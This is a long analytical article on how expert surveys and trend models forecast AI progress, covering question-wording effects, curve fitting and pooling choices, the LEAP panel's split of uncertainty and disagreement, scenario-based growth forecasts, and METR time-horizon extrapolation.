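Respondents asked to name years for given probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 20 years away, while those asked to name probabilities for given years put it 40 years away. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in their own survey, where asking for years at fixed probabilities shortened the expected wait by 57%. Sarma and colleagues estimated that wording shifts forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys by 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same, which is less than the 20-year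 gap between the raw medians.

The form also changes how uncertain people appear. The probability rises from 10% to 50% over 15 years in the first row of the table and over 30 years in the second. An analyst who had only one row could be wrong by a factor of two about both the central forecast and the uncertainty.

The effect also appears for nearer, narrower milestones. Adamczewski compares the same two question forms for the job of a retail salesperson. Asked for the chance that machines could do the job by 2043, the median respondent gave 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named a year before 2043.

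It is unclear why asking for a year produces earlier dates than asking for a probability. Respondents who must name a year for a 90% chance have to suppose that the milestone arrives, which may make an early date feel natural, while those given a list that starts with "10 years" may be drawn to a low probability. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that it was ambiguous which form was more accurate in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts pools the two, so its published medians lie somewhere between the answers given by the two halves of the sample.

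### Tasks and occupations

Wording matters even more when the milestone changes from tasks to occupations. The median date for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, was 69 years earlier than the median for full automation of labor, which is defined by occupations, in the 2023 survey and 56 years earlier in the latest one. Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, or soon will, so HLMI should come at about the same time as full automation of labor, or later.

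Sarma and colleagues say full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But the questionnaire's instruction to consider feasibility rules out this reading, although some respondents may have ignored that instruction.

The questions also differ in that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so its date is conditional on that assumption. This difference accounts for little of the gap. Suppose respondents see a 10% chance of such a disruption and think it would prevent HLMI altogether. Their overall chance then reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 50 ÷ 0.9 = 55.6%. The pooled 2023 HLMI curve takes 63 years to rise from 50% to 80%, and its rise slows over that period, so the extra 5.6 points would take at most about 12 years.

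The order of the questions may contribute more to the gap. Respondents consider several particular occupations just before they answer about full automation of labor, and it is easier to think of obstacles to replacing a surgeon than to automating "every task". Nobody has established that this is the cause. According to Portfolio, the latest survey still describes the size of the gap as unclear.

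Two descriptions of almost the same event produce central forecasts more than half a century apart, which makes it hard to treat 2042 as the considered view of the field. The shift between 2022 and 2024 is more robust, because AI Impacts kept nearly all the questions the same between rounds and both dates moved earlier.

### Which modelling choices matter

In a 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski changed the processing of the 2023 answers one step at a time. He started with the gamma distribution, which has only two parameters and so generally can't pass exactly through three points. He replaced it with flexible curves that always pass through all three, and he saw no good reason to have imposed a gamma.

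He also objected to least squares. In one of his examples a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted gamma gave 99.98%. The two probabilities look close, but the odds differ by a factor of 777. Least squares lets this happen because it looks only at the distance between the probabilities. Had the curve given 80% instead, the squared error would have been the same, at about 0.01. The alternative is the log loss. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, it is

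−[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)].

When p is 90%, a fit of 80% raises the log loss 0.04 above its minimum, while a fit of 99.98% raises it 0.53, about 14 times as much. Adamczewski estimates that least squares produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses.

Changing the family of distributions or the loss function barely moved the pooled curve. He writes that he does not fully understand why, given how systematic some of the errors were. A large part of the explanation is probably that most individual fits were acceptable. The gamma fit is still an unreliable guide to what one particular researcher believes.

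The results also depended heavily on whether he used the question about tasks, the question about occupations, or both, and on whether he pooled the probabilities by taking their mean or their median. The table shows his preferred curve beside the two that earlier analyses reported.

| Curve | Pooling | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and occupations together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
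| Tasks only (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

(The paper by Grace and colleagues gives 2116 where Adamczewski's table has 2110.)

The year 2843 is a result of averaging the respondents' curves. If a quarter of respondents give a probability near zero, the average cannot go much above 75%, however sure the others are. By 2500, most of the fitted curves put the probability that all occupations are automated near 100%, but a sceptical minority still holds the average down. At early dates, averaging raises the probability instead. The median answer for the chance of full automation of labor within 20 years was 2%, but a few high answers pulled the average up to 12%. Averaging therefore produces a flatter curve than taking the median does.

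The pooling rule has little effect on the median. When Adamczewski applies his own settings to tasks and occupations separately, his median years are very close to the published ones. His combined median of 2073 is 26 years later than the familiar 2047 because it includes the answers about occupations. The median therefore depends mainly on how the milestone is worded. The width of the pooled curve depends heavily on the pooling rule, so the published range partly reflects the analysts' choice of rule as well as researchers' uncertainty.

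### The median expert and the middle half

Adamczewski suggests the following summary. The median expert thinks it 20% likely that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities between 1% and 60%. For 2103, they ranged from 25% to 100%. (Nobody answered a question about either year, so all these figures come from the fitted curves.)

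The first pair of numbers shows the uncertainty of the pooled forecast, and the second shows the disagreement among experts, which is large. At least a quarter of them are practically certain that machines will be able to do all human work by 2103, and at least another quarter put the chance at 25% or less. The original plots showed little of this disagreement. They included a few dozen individual curves and a 95% band around the average, but the band covered only the sampling error in that average. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the average of 1,600 of them has a standard error of 35 ÷ √1,600, or about 0.9 points, so the band would be narrow even if the experts disagreed widely. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would fill nearly the whole plot.

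Some of that spread arises because the pool combines answers to different questions, and Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable instead of divided. But the raw answers suggest that wording explains less of the spread than disagreement among researchers who read the same question. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. Among those asked when full automation of labor would have a 50% chance of happening, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 20 to 200 years away.

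His decision to merge tasks and occupations is more debatable. He gives the two equal weight, which required resampling the answers about occupations because fewer people had received that question. A different weighting would move the median away from 2073, which is not the answer to any question respondents saw. He found seven academic works that quoted either result from the 2023 survey, of which six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. He argues that readers will remember one number whatever the analysts do, and that a merged number at least stops them from choosing the one they like. He also points out that earlier analyses had already combined answers to different wordings by merging the two question forms. He has moderate confidence in the merger, and would rather see people quote two points on the curve than any single year.

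### The median of the parameters

Zhang and colleagues also fitted gamma curves by least squares but combined them differently. They took the median of the respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters, and drew a single gamma curve from those two medians. They had planned to average the probabilities, as the 2016 survey did, but switched because they had seen evidence that the newer method gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers.

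A weakness of the method is that the median shape and the median scale can come from different people. Suppose that three respondents have the following curves:

| Respondent | Shape | Scale in years | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 1.6 | 15.6 | 20 years |
| Gustav | 4 | 5 | 18 years |
| Hana | 3 | 40 | 107 years |

The median shape is Hana's 3, and the median scale is Farah's 15.6. A gamma curve with those parameters reaches 50% after 42 years, but two of the three respondents expected the milestone in about half that time. The time to reach 50% is 20 years when we take the median probability at each date and 28 years when we average the probabilities.

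In the actual survey, the choice of pooling method barely changed the central forecast. The 289 researchers who answered the question put a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence at 2060 by the median-parameters method, and averaging the probabilities gave almost the same year. (Their definition was somewhat easier to meet than HLMI. It required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.) But the median-parameters curve rose faster, so it implied a narrower range of dates. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the gamma distribution, which can't represent "never", and advise caution about the far end of the curve. Adamczewski, using another sample and another pooling rule, also found that different ways of combining the same answers gave similar central dates but different spreads.

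### Earlier dates and narrower ranges

Because each respondent gives three points, analysts can study central forecasts and uncertainty separately. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did this with a 2018 survey that asked how many years it would take before various shares of paid human tasks could be automated. They used each person's job, region, gender and conference to predict the logarithm of their 50% answer in one regression, and the logarithm of the gap between their 10% and 90% answers in another.

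The conference that respondents attended mattered most to their forecasts. Attendees of the one devoted to human-level AI expected every milestone sooner, and gave narrower ranges, than attendees of the two general conferences. For a single system able to do 99% of human tasks, the coefficients were −0.77 for the median and −0.76 for the range. If the logarithms are natural, the wait was about 54% shorter and the range about 53% narrower.

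The enthusiasts were more confident in terms of years, but not relative to how long they expected to wait. Someone who expects a milestone in 20 years, with an 80% range 45 years wide, is proportionally about as unsure as someone who expects it in 40 years with a range of 90. Changing the scale parameter of a gamma curve has this effect, because it multiplies the median and the range by the same factor. When a survey's dates move earlier and its ranges narrow at the same time, the narrowing is therefore weak evidence that researchers have become more certain.

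### A median that depends on arrival

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts first whether AGI would arrive and then when. It defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

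Fitting a gamma curve avoids the two-step question by assuming that the milestone will eventually arrive. The institute's method keeps "never, or not this century" as a separate answer, so readers must multiply its date probabilities by the chance that the milestone arrives this century before using them.

The 40% is only approximate because it is the product of two separate medians, which can differ considerably from the median of the panellists' own products. Suppose three panellists give chances of 95%, 80% and 40% that AGI arrives before 2100. Their chances that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 at all, are 70%, 20% and 50%, in the same order. The two medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panellists' own products are 66.5%, 16% and 20%, with a median of 20%. If their second answers were instead 50%, 70% and 20%, the two medians would stay the same, but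 the median of the products would be 47.5%.

Even the conditional date of 2050 is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts reports for HLMI, although HLMI looks like the harder milestone because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. The definitions therefore cannot explain the gap. The panel also answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents, with newer systems to look at. The gap has to come from who was asked or how the questions were asked, including the requirement that most of the panel agree that AGI exists, which could take some time after AGI arrives.

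## Panels that ask experts for ranges

The Forecasting Research Institute usually asks its panel how high some measure of AI will be by a given date. On many questions, each panellist gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so analysts can estimate that person's expected level and uncertainty separately.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025, and the institute plans to survey it every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and reports the results of the first three surveys.

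### Who answers

The 339 experts consist of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The organisers looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited authors and staff who had worked on leading models. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

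The experts who took part differed from those the organisers had approached. Only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those approached, and 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, compared with 14%. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for this, which brings the laboratory share to 16% and the effective altruism share to 12%, and they report that the main results barely change. They also give each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight, so policy researchers, who make up 35% of the experts, each count for less than average.

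The institute awards prizes for accuracy, using a scoring rule that rewards honest percentiles. When an expert gives a 25th percentile, the penalty for each point of error is three times as large if the outcome is below that answer as it is if the outcome is above it. Raising the answer by one point therefore gains 0.25 if the outcome is higher and loses 0.75 if it is lower. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of a lower outcome is 25%, so the expert's best answer is their true 25th percentile. The prizes probably do less to encourage care over forecasts for 2040, since nobody will know the outcomes for well over a decade.

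### From three answers to a variance

Ivan, an invented expert, forecasts global private investment in AI in 2030. His percentiles are $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion, the same as the panel's median answers. Investment can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so Murphy and colleagues would fit a gamma distribution to these numbers. For an outcome with limits at both ends, such as a percentage, they use a beta distribution.

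If Q(u) is the value below which the fitted curve puts a share u of the probability, the best fit is the one that makes

[Q(0.25) − 175]² + [Q(0.5) − 260]² + [Q(0.75) − 400]²

as small as possible. Ivan's best gamma curve comes within $8 billion of each of his answers. It has a mean of about $300 billion and a standard deviation of about $180 billion. AI Impacts fits its curves by comparing probabilities, but this method compares dollars, so a 5% miss on Ivan's highest answer matters more than a 5% miss on his lowest.

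Murphy and colleagues then combine the fitted curves in a linear pool, using each expert's weight instead of equal weights. They use the law of total variance to split the pool's variance into the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Across all the questions that let experts give ranges, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

### Results for particular questions

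The table shows the middle half of the pooled distribution, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, for three questions about the United States.

| Question | Year | Pooled middle half | Uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030 | 7.3% to 34.6% | 53% | 47% |
| Share of ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles | 2027 | 2.7% to 20.1% | 53% | 47% |
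| Share of ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles | 2030 | 6.9% to 46.2% | 53% | 47% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved drugs | 2027 | 1.1% to 6.8% | 41% | 59% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved drugs | 2030 | 2.4% to 15.7% | 41% | 59% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved drugs | 2040 | 8.4% to 53.8% | 48% | 52% |

The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of work hours in 2030. The middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, a gap of 21 points. The median answers for the experts' own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, a gap of 19 points. The spread between experts was therefore about as wide as the typical expert's own range, so the raw answers support the roughly even split between disagreement and individual uncertainty without any curve fitting.

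Uncertainty and disagreement are both larger in forecasts for later years. For work hours, the pooled standard deviation is 5.7 percentage points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030, while the share of the variance due to uncertainty falls from 65% to 53%. The standard deviation due to uncertainty therefore rises from about 4.6 points in 2025 to 16 in 2030, and the standard deviation due to disagreement rises from about 3.4 to 15.

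Some of this growth reflects higher expected levels. The pooled middle half for AI-discovered drugs widens from 13 points in 2030 to 45 in 2040, but in both years its upper end is about 6.5 times its lower end. Relative to the expected level, the experts as a group are no less certain about 2040 than about 2030.

A ceiling on scores has the opposite effect. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and the best AI score was 19% when the panel made its forecasts. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, a quarter of the experts expected 60% or less, and 23% expected at least 90%. If an expert's central forecast is 95%, the actual score can exceed it by at most five points. A narrow range near 100% is therefore weak evidence of how well that expert understands AI progress.

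### Why 51% is too much disagreement

If forecasters judge their own accuracy correctly, their disagreement should not exceed their uncertainty. Knüppel and Krüger (2021) proved that when forecasters' stated variances are right on average, the variance of a linear pool exceeds the variance of the average forecast's error by twice the expected disagreement. In LEAP, disagreement is 51% of the pooled variance, so the error in the experts' average forecast should have a variance of 100 − 102 = −2% of the pooled variance, which is impossible. For AI-discovered drugs in 2030, the result is 100 − 118 = −18%.

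A small error in the fitted curves could explain the −2, but even a result of zero would mean that the panel's average forecast was always exactly right, which nobody expects. The most likely explanation is that many experts give ranges that are too narrow. If shocks common to all the experts had a variance as large as the disagreement between them, the variance reflecting their true uncertainty would be 102 instead of 49, and their ranges would need to be about 44% wider.

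Differences in how experts understand a question could also contribute. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI tutoring in schools because forecasters had read it in opposing ways. Smaller misunderstandings may have gone unnoticed in the remaining questions.

The extra disagreement about drugs does not by itself mean the panel's drug forecast is worse. Knüppel and Krüger show that, under conditions that include bell-shaped distributions, the amount of disagreement in a linear pool does not predict the size of its errors.

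### Questions with no range to give

LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, one of which is already solved. The median expert gave a 60% chance, with quartiles of 30% and 81%.

Each expert here gives only a probability p, which fixes the variance at p(1 − p) however much the expert knows. The quartiles of 30% and 81% therefore show only how much the experts disagree, not a range for any one expert's forecast.

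For yes-or-no questions, the law of total variance can still split the pooled variance. Five equal groups of experts who answered 10%, 30%, 60%, 81% and 95% would match the panel's median and quartiles. Their average is 55%, and disagreement would account for 40% of the variance. Comparing this share with the 51% for numerical questions would be misleading, because the share for a yes-or-no question depends heavily on how likely the event is. If half the experts thought an event was impossible and the other half gave it a 4% chance, disagreement would account for only 2% of the variance. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends the theory of disagreement to a wide family of scoring rules, including rules for discrete outcomes. Such measures still can't recover experts' ranges if the panel didn't ask for them.

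For another LEAP question, the panel forecast what percentage of panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a 23% chance, although the panel had not been asked for probabilities. Someone who is sure that 40% of panellists will choose "rapid" would answer 40%. Someone who sees a 40% chance that all of them will, and otherwise expects none to, might also answer 40%, because that is the average of the possible shares. Only the second person gives rapid progress a 40% chance. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both the paper and its launch post after readers raised problems with the wording.

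### Later surveys

The institute's post about the fourth survey, which ran in November and December 2025, gives medians and some quartiles but does not split the variance. Disagreement was still large. For the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert expected a best score of 33% by the end of 2030, while the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports. (A new model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.)

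Short posts are a poor guide to such details. Good Judgment, which maintains the list of superforecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report on the fifth survey differs greatly from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The institute notes that the eighth survey, in 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the original survey. Repeated questions will show whether individual panellists are becoming more certain or their forecasts are converging.

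### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

A single forecast of economic growth combines how capable the forecaster expects AI to become with how they expect capable AI to affect the economy. Suppose Julia gives rapid AI progress a 50% chance, and expects growth of 4% a year if it happens and 2% if not. Karl gives it a 10% chance, and expects growth of 12% if it happens and 2% if not. Both expect 3% on average, even though they disagree about how likely rapid progress is and how much it would raise growth.

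*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked for growth forecasts under different AI capability scenarios and for the chance of each scenario, to separate respondents' views on capabilities from their views on economic effects. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and its respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI experts (policy researchers and employees of AI companies), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

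The scenarios describe AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, it can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. Each scenario describes what AI can do, whether or not businesses have adopted it, and a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are now.

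The table gives each group's median answers. The growth rates are annual rates for the American economy in 2050.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth if slow | Growth if moderate | Growth if rapid | Growth overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 15% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
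| General public | 19% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The economists are also less certain about growth in the rapid scenario. Their median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth in 2050 are 0.4% and 5.0% overall, but 1.0% and 7.0% in that scenario. In the rapid scenario, experts expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attribute about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

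### Disagreement about pace and about effects

Karger and colleagues split the variance of these forecasts into four parts. They first merge the slow and moderate scenarios, leaving only rapid and not rapid. To draw a random outcome from the pooled distribution, one picks an expert, then a scenario using that expert's probabilities, then an outcome from the expert's distribution for that scenario.

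Within each scenario, the variance divides into uncertainty and disagreement in the usual way. More variance comes from not knowing which scenario will occur. If the pooled means of the two scenarios are g points apart and expert i gives the rapid one a probability p_i, this variance is

g² × average of p_i(1 − p_i) + g² × variance of the p_i.

The first term is the experts' uncertainty about the pace of AI progress, and the second is their disagreement about it.

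In the paper's example, forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if not. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% or 2.4%. The pooled mean for the rapid scenario is 7.6%, because A's forecast is weighted four times as heavily as B's, in proportion to the probabilities they gave. The pooled mean for the other scenario is 2.24%, so the gap is 5.36 percentage points. The variance of the two probabilities, 40% and 10%, is 0.0225. Disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is therefore contributes 5.36² × 0.0225 = 0.65 to a total variance of 6.05, or 11%.

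The next table compares this example with the results for economists and AI experts together. (Participation is the share of adults working or looking for work.)

| Part of the variance | Example | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within scenarios | 7.8% | 79.1% | 69.1% | 44.7% |
| Disagreement within scenarios | 3.1% | 15.5% | 26.3% | 51.5% |
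| Uncertainty about pace | 78.4% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement about pace | 10.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree much more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it will come. For economic growth in 2050, disagreement within scenarios is almost 90 times as large as disagreement about the pace of AI progress.

This is largely because the experts expect similar growth in the two scenarios. The published shares imply a gap of only about 1.5 points between the pooled means for 2050. Even if half the experts were certain of rapid progress and half were certain it would not happen, disagreement about pace would contribute 0.25 × 1.5² = 0.56 to the variance, compared with about 1.3 from disagreement within scenarios.

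The larger figure is less clearly a measure of disagreement about highly capable AI. Of the 26.3% for growth in 2050, only 6.8 percentage points come from the rapid scenario. The other 19.5 come from the merged slow and moderate scenarios, where experts may also disagree about matters such as population ageing. The experts disagree more about growth in the rapid scenario, but it contributes little because they think it unlikely. A rough calculation from the published shares puts the standard deviation of their mean growth forecasts at about 1.7 points in the rapid scenario and 1.1 in the merged one.

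The scenarios also stop in 2030. Of two experts who both expect slow progress until then, one may expect highly capable AI in 2035 and the other in 2070. If this changes their growth forecasts for 2050, the method counts the difference as disagreement about AI's effects, though it is about pace. The 2030 forecasts mostly avoid this problem and still show far more disagreement within scenarios than about pace. But AI would have almost no time to change the economy by 2030.

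Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about pace, since the middle half of the experts gave the slow scenario a probability between 18% and 60%. That disagreement matters little for growth. The two scenarios' median growth forecasts for 2050 are only 0.6 points apart, so it would probably account for less than 1% of the variance.

### How much the method matters

LEAP asks for quartiles, so half of each expert's probability lies outside the range the expert gives. On a bell curve, that half accounts for 93% of the variance. Most of the measured uncertainty therefore depends on the shape of the fitted curve outside the range, where the experts gave no estimates. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable there. Karger and colleagues asked for 10th and 90th percentiles, which reduces the share of variance from outside the range to 65% on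 a bell curve.

The choice of curve can make a large difference. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve, fits Ivan's answers slightly better than the gamma does. Switching to it raises his 99th percentile from about $880 billion to about $1,110 billion and his standard deviation from about $180 billion to about $220 billion, which increases his variance by over 40%. If every expert's variance rose by 40% and the disagreement stayed the same, uncertainty's share of LEAP's total would rise from 49% to 57%.

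Many of the panel's published quartiles are round numbers such as 10%, 25% and 50%, which suggests that many experts round their answers. An expert whose quartiles are 12% and 23% might report 10% and 25%, which would widen the range from 11 percentage points to 15 and nearly double the fitted variance. Another expert might round 13% and 22% to 15% and 20%, which would cut the variance by about two thirds. These errors partly cancel out across hundreds of experts, but they make any one expert's fitted uncertainty unreliable. Rounding matters most for outcomes near zero, such as AI-discovered drugs in 2027.

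A respondent's forecasts by scenario can also contradict their overall forecast. Lena, another invented respondent, expects growth of 2.5% overall, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. She gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens. To average 2.5%, she must expect about 1.6% otherwise. The gap between 6% and 1.6% alone produces a variance of 3.1, but her overall forecast has a variance of 1. When Karger and colleagues split the variance, they left out 16% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2050 and about 40% of the public's, probably because of contradictions like this. Their variance shares describe only the people whose answers were consistent.

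The choice of panel directly affects how much its members disagree. Murphy and colleagues let invitees suggest others, and encouraged them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This added 172 names to the invitation list. It is a sensible way to find a range of views, but it also means the amount of disagreement partly reflects how the organisers recruited.

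A small group with unusual views can considerably change the share of variance that comes from disagreement. Suppose the organisers replaced a tenth of the panel with people who were equally certain but whose mean forecasts for AI-assisted work hours in 2030 were 40 percentage points higher. The variance from disagreement would rise from about 230 to 350, and its share of the total from 47% to 58%, without anyone changing their forecast. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four professions, so changing the mix of professions would probably matter less. Weighting can't correct for differences in outlook that the organisers did not measure.

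LEAP's panellists answered a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey in February 2026. The median economist on LEAP gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the original survey. But when economists were asked to assume rapid progress, the two groups' median forecasts for growth in 2030 were similar, at 3.0% on LEAP and 3.3% in the original survey. LEAP's economists answered somewhat later on average, so newer AI systems may explain part of the difference in their views about the pace of progress.

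## Forecasts built from capability trends

A panellist can give a median and quartiles without explaining where they came from. A modeller who extends a measured trend has to state each assumption, so readers can trace the central forecast and the uncertainty back to particular inputs. For a quantity that grows by doubling, such as the time horizon of AI systems, the basic calculation is

time to milestone = doubling time × number of doublings still needed.

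The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the required level to the current level. Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours and a milestone requires 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year. The horizon must grow 125-fold, which takes about 7 doublings. The table shows the wait for the milestone at three doubling times. METR's data give 89 days or 196 days, depending on the period, and Kokotajlo uses 4 months.

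| Doubling time | Wait for a 2,000-hour horizon | Wait for a 6,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | 25 months |
| 4 months | 28 months | 34 months |
| 196 days | 45 months | 55 months |

The 1.6 extra doublings in the last column cost about five months at the fastest pace and ten at the slowest.

### Uncertainty about the pace and the threshold

Marta, an invented modeller, expects each doubling to take 4 months, with a standard deviation of 1 month. She thinks 7 doublings remain, with a standard deviation of 2, and she treats the two inputs as independent. Her mean is 4 × 7 = 28 months. For a product of independent quantities, the variance is

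(4² × 2²) + (7² × 1²) + (1² × 2²) = 64 + 49 + 4 = 117,

which gives a standard deviation of 10.8 months. Her doubt about the number of doublings contributes 64, or 55% of the variance, and her doubt about the pace contributes 49, or 42%. The remaining 4 arises because a mistake about the pace costs more when more doublings remain. If Marta learned that the pace was exactly 4 months, her standard deviation would fall only to 8 months, because trend data can't tell her what horizon the milestone requires.

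The two inputs may be correlated. If AI systems prove bad at long, untidy projects, doublings could become slower and the milestone could require a longer horizon. With a correlation of 0.5 and bell curves for both inputs, Marta's mean rises to 29 months and her standard deviation to 13.2. The correlation could also be negative. If METR's tasks are much tidier than real work, measured horizons may double quickly while the milestone requires a very long one. A correlation of −0.5 cuts the standard deviation to 7.9 months. A simulation that draws the two inputs separately can therefore produce the wrong range even if the range for each input is right.

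### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR has AI systems attempt tasks in software and AI research. It gets the length of each task by timing skilled people or, where it has no successful timed attempt, by asking a researcher to estimate it. It then fits a curve to each system's results:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β].

The 50% time horizon is h, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts h at 11 hours 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. At that β, success falls slowly enough that the model would still have a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

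METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives confidence intervals for earlier models from Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

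These figures date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR has human timings for only five of those 31, and no task is longer than 30 hours. In its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A few tasks can also change measurements near the top of the range substantially. Without the tasks that METR has made public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on five public research tasks. METR found no sign that Anthropic had trained the model on them.

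A model's estimated 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, which kept the predicted success rate high on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

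METR released a new version of its horizon plot in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. METR's own account of the update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

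### How much of the uncertainty is statistical

Measurement error has little effect on distant dates. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is half a doubling, or 2 months at a pace of one doubling every 4 months. That is a variance of 4 square months, out of the 64 that came from Marta's doubt about the number of doublings.

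The fitted trend adds somewhat more uncertainty. METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Over seven doublings, that interval becomes 25 to 37 months. The standard deviation is about 3.2 months, so the trend accounts for about 10 of the 49 square months of variance that Marta assigns to the pace.

The choice of starting year matters more than the interval does. METR's doubling time is 196 days on data since 2019 and 89 days on data since 2024, and both lie outside the interval for data since 2023. The interval is based on the assumption that a single steady trend has held since 2023, so it can't account for the chance that the pace changed in 2024. The task mix also affects the slope. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by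 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves hadn't changed.

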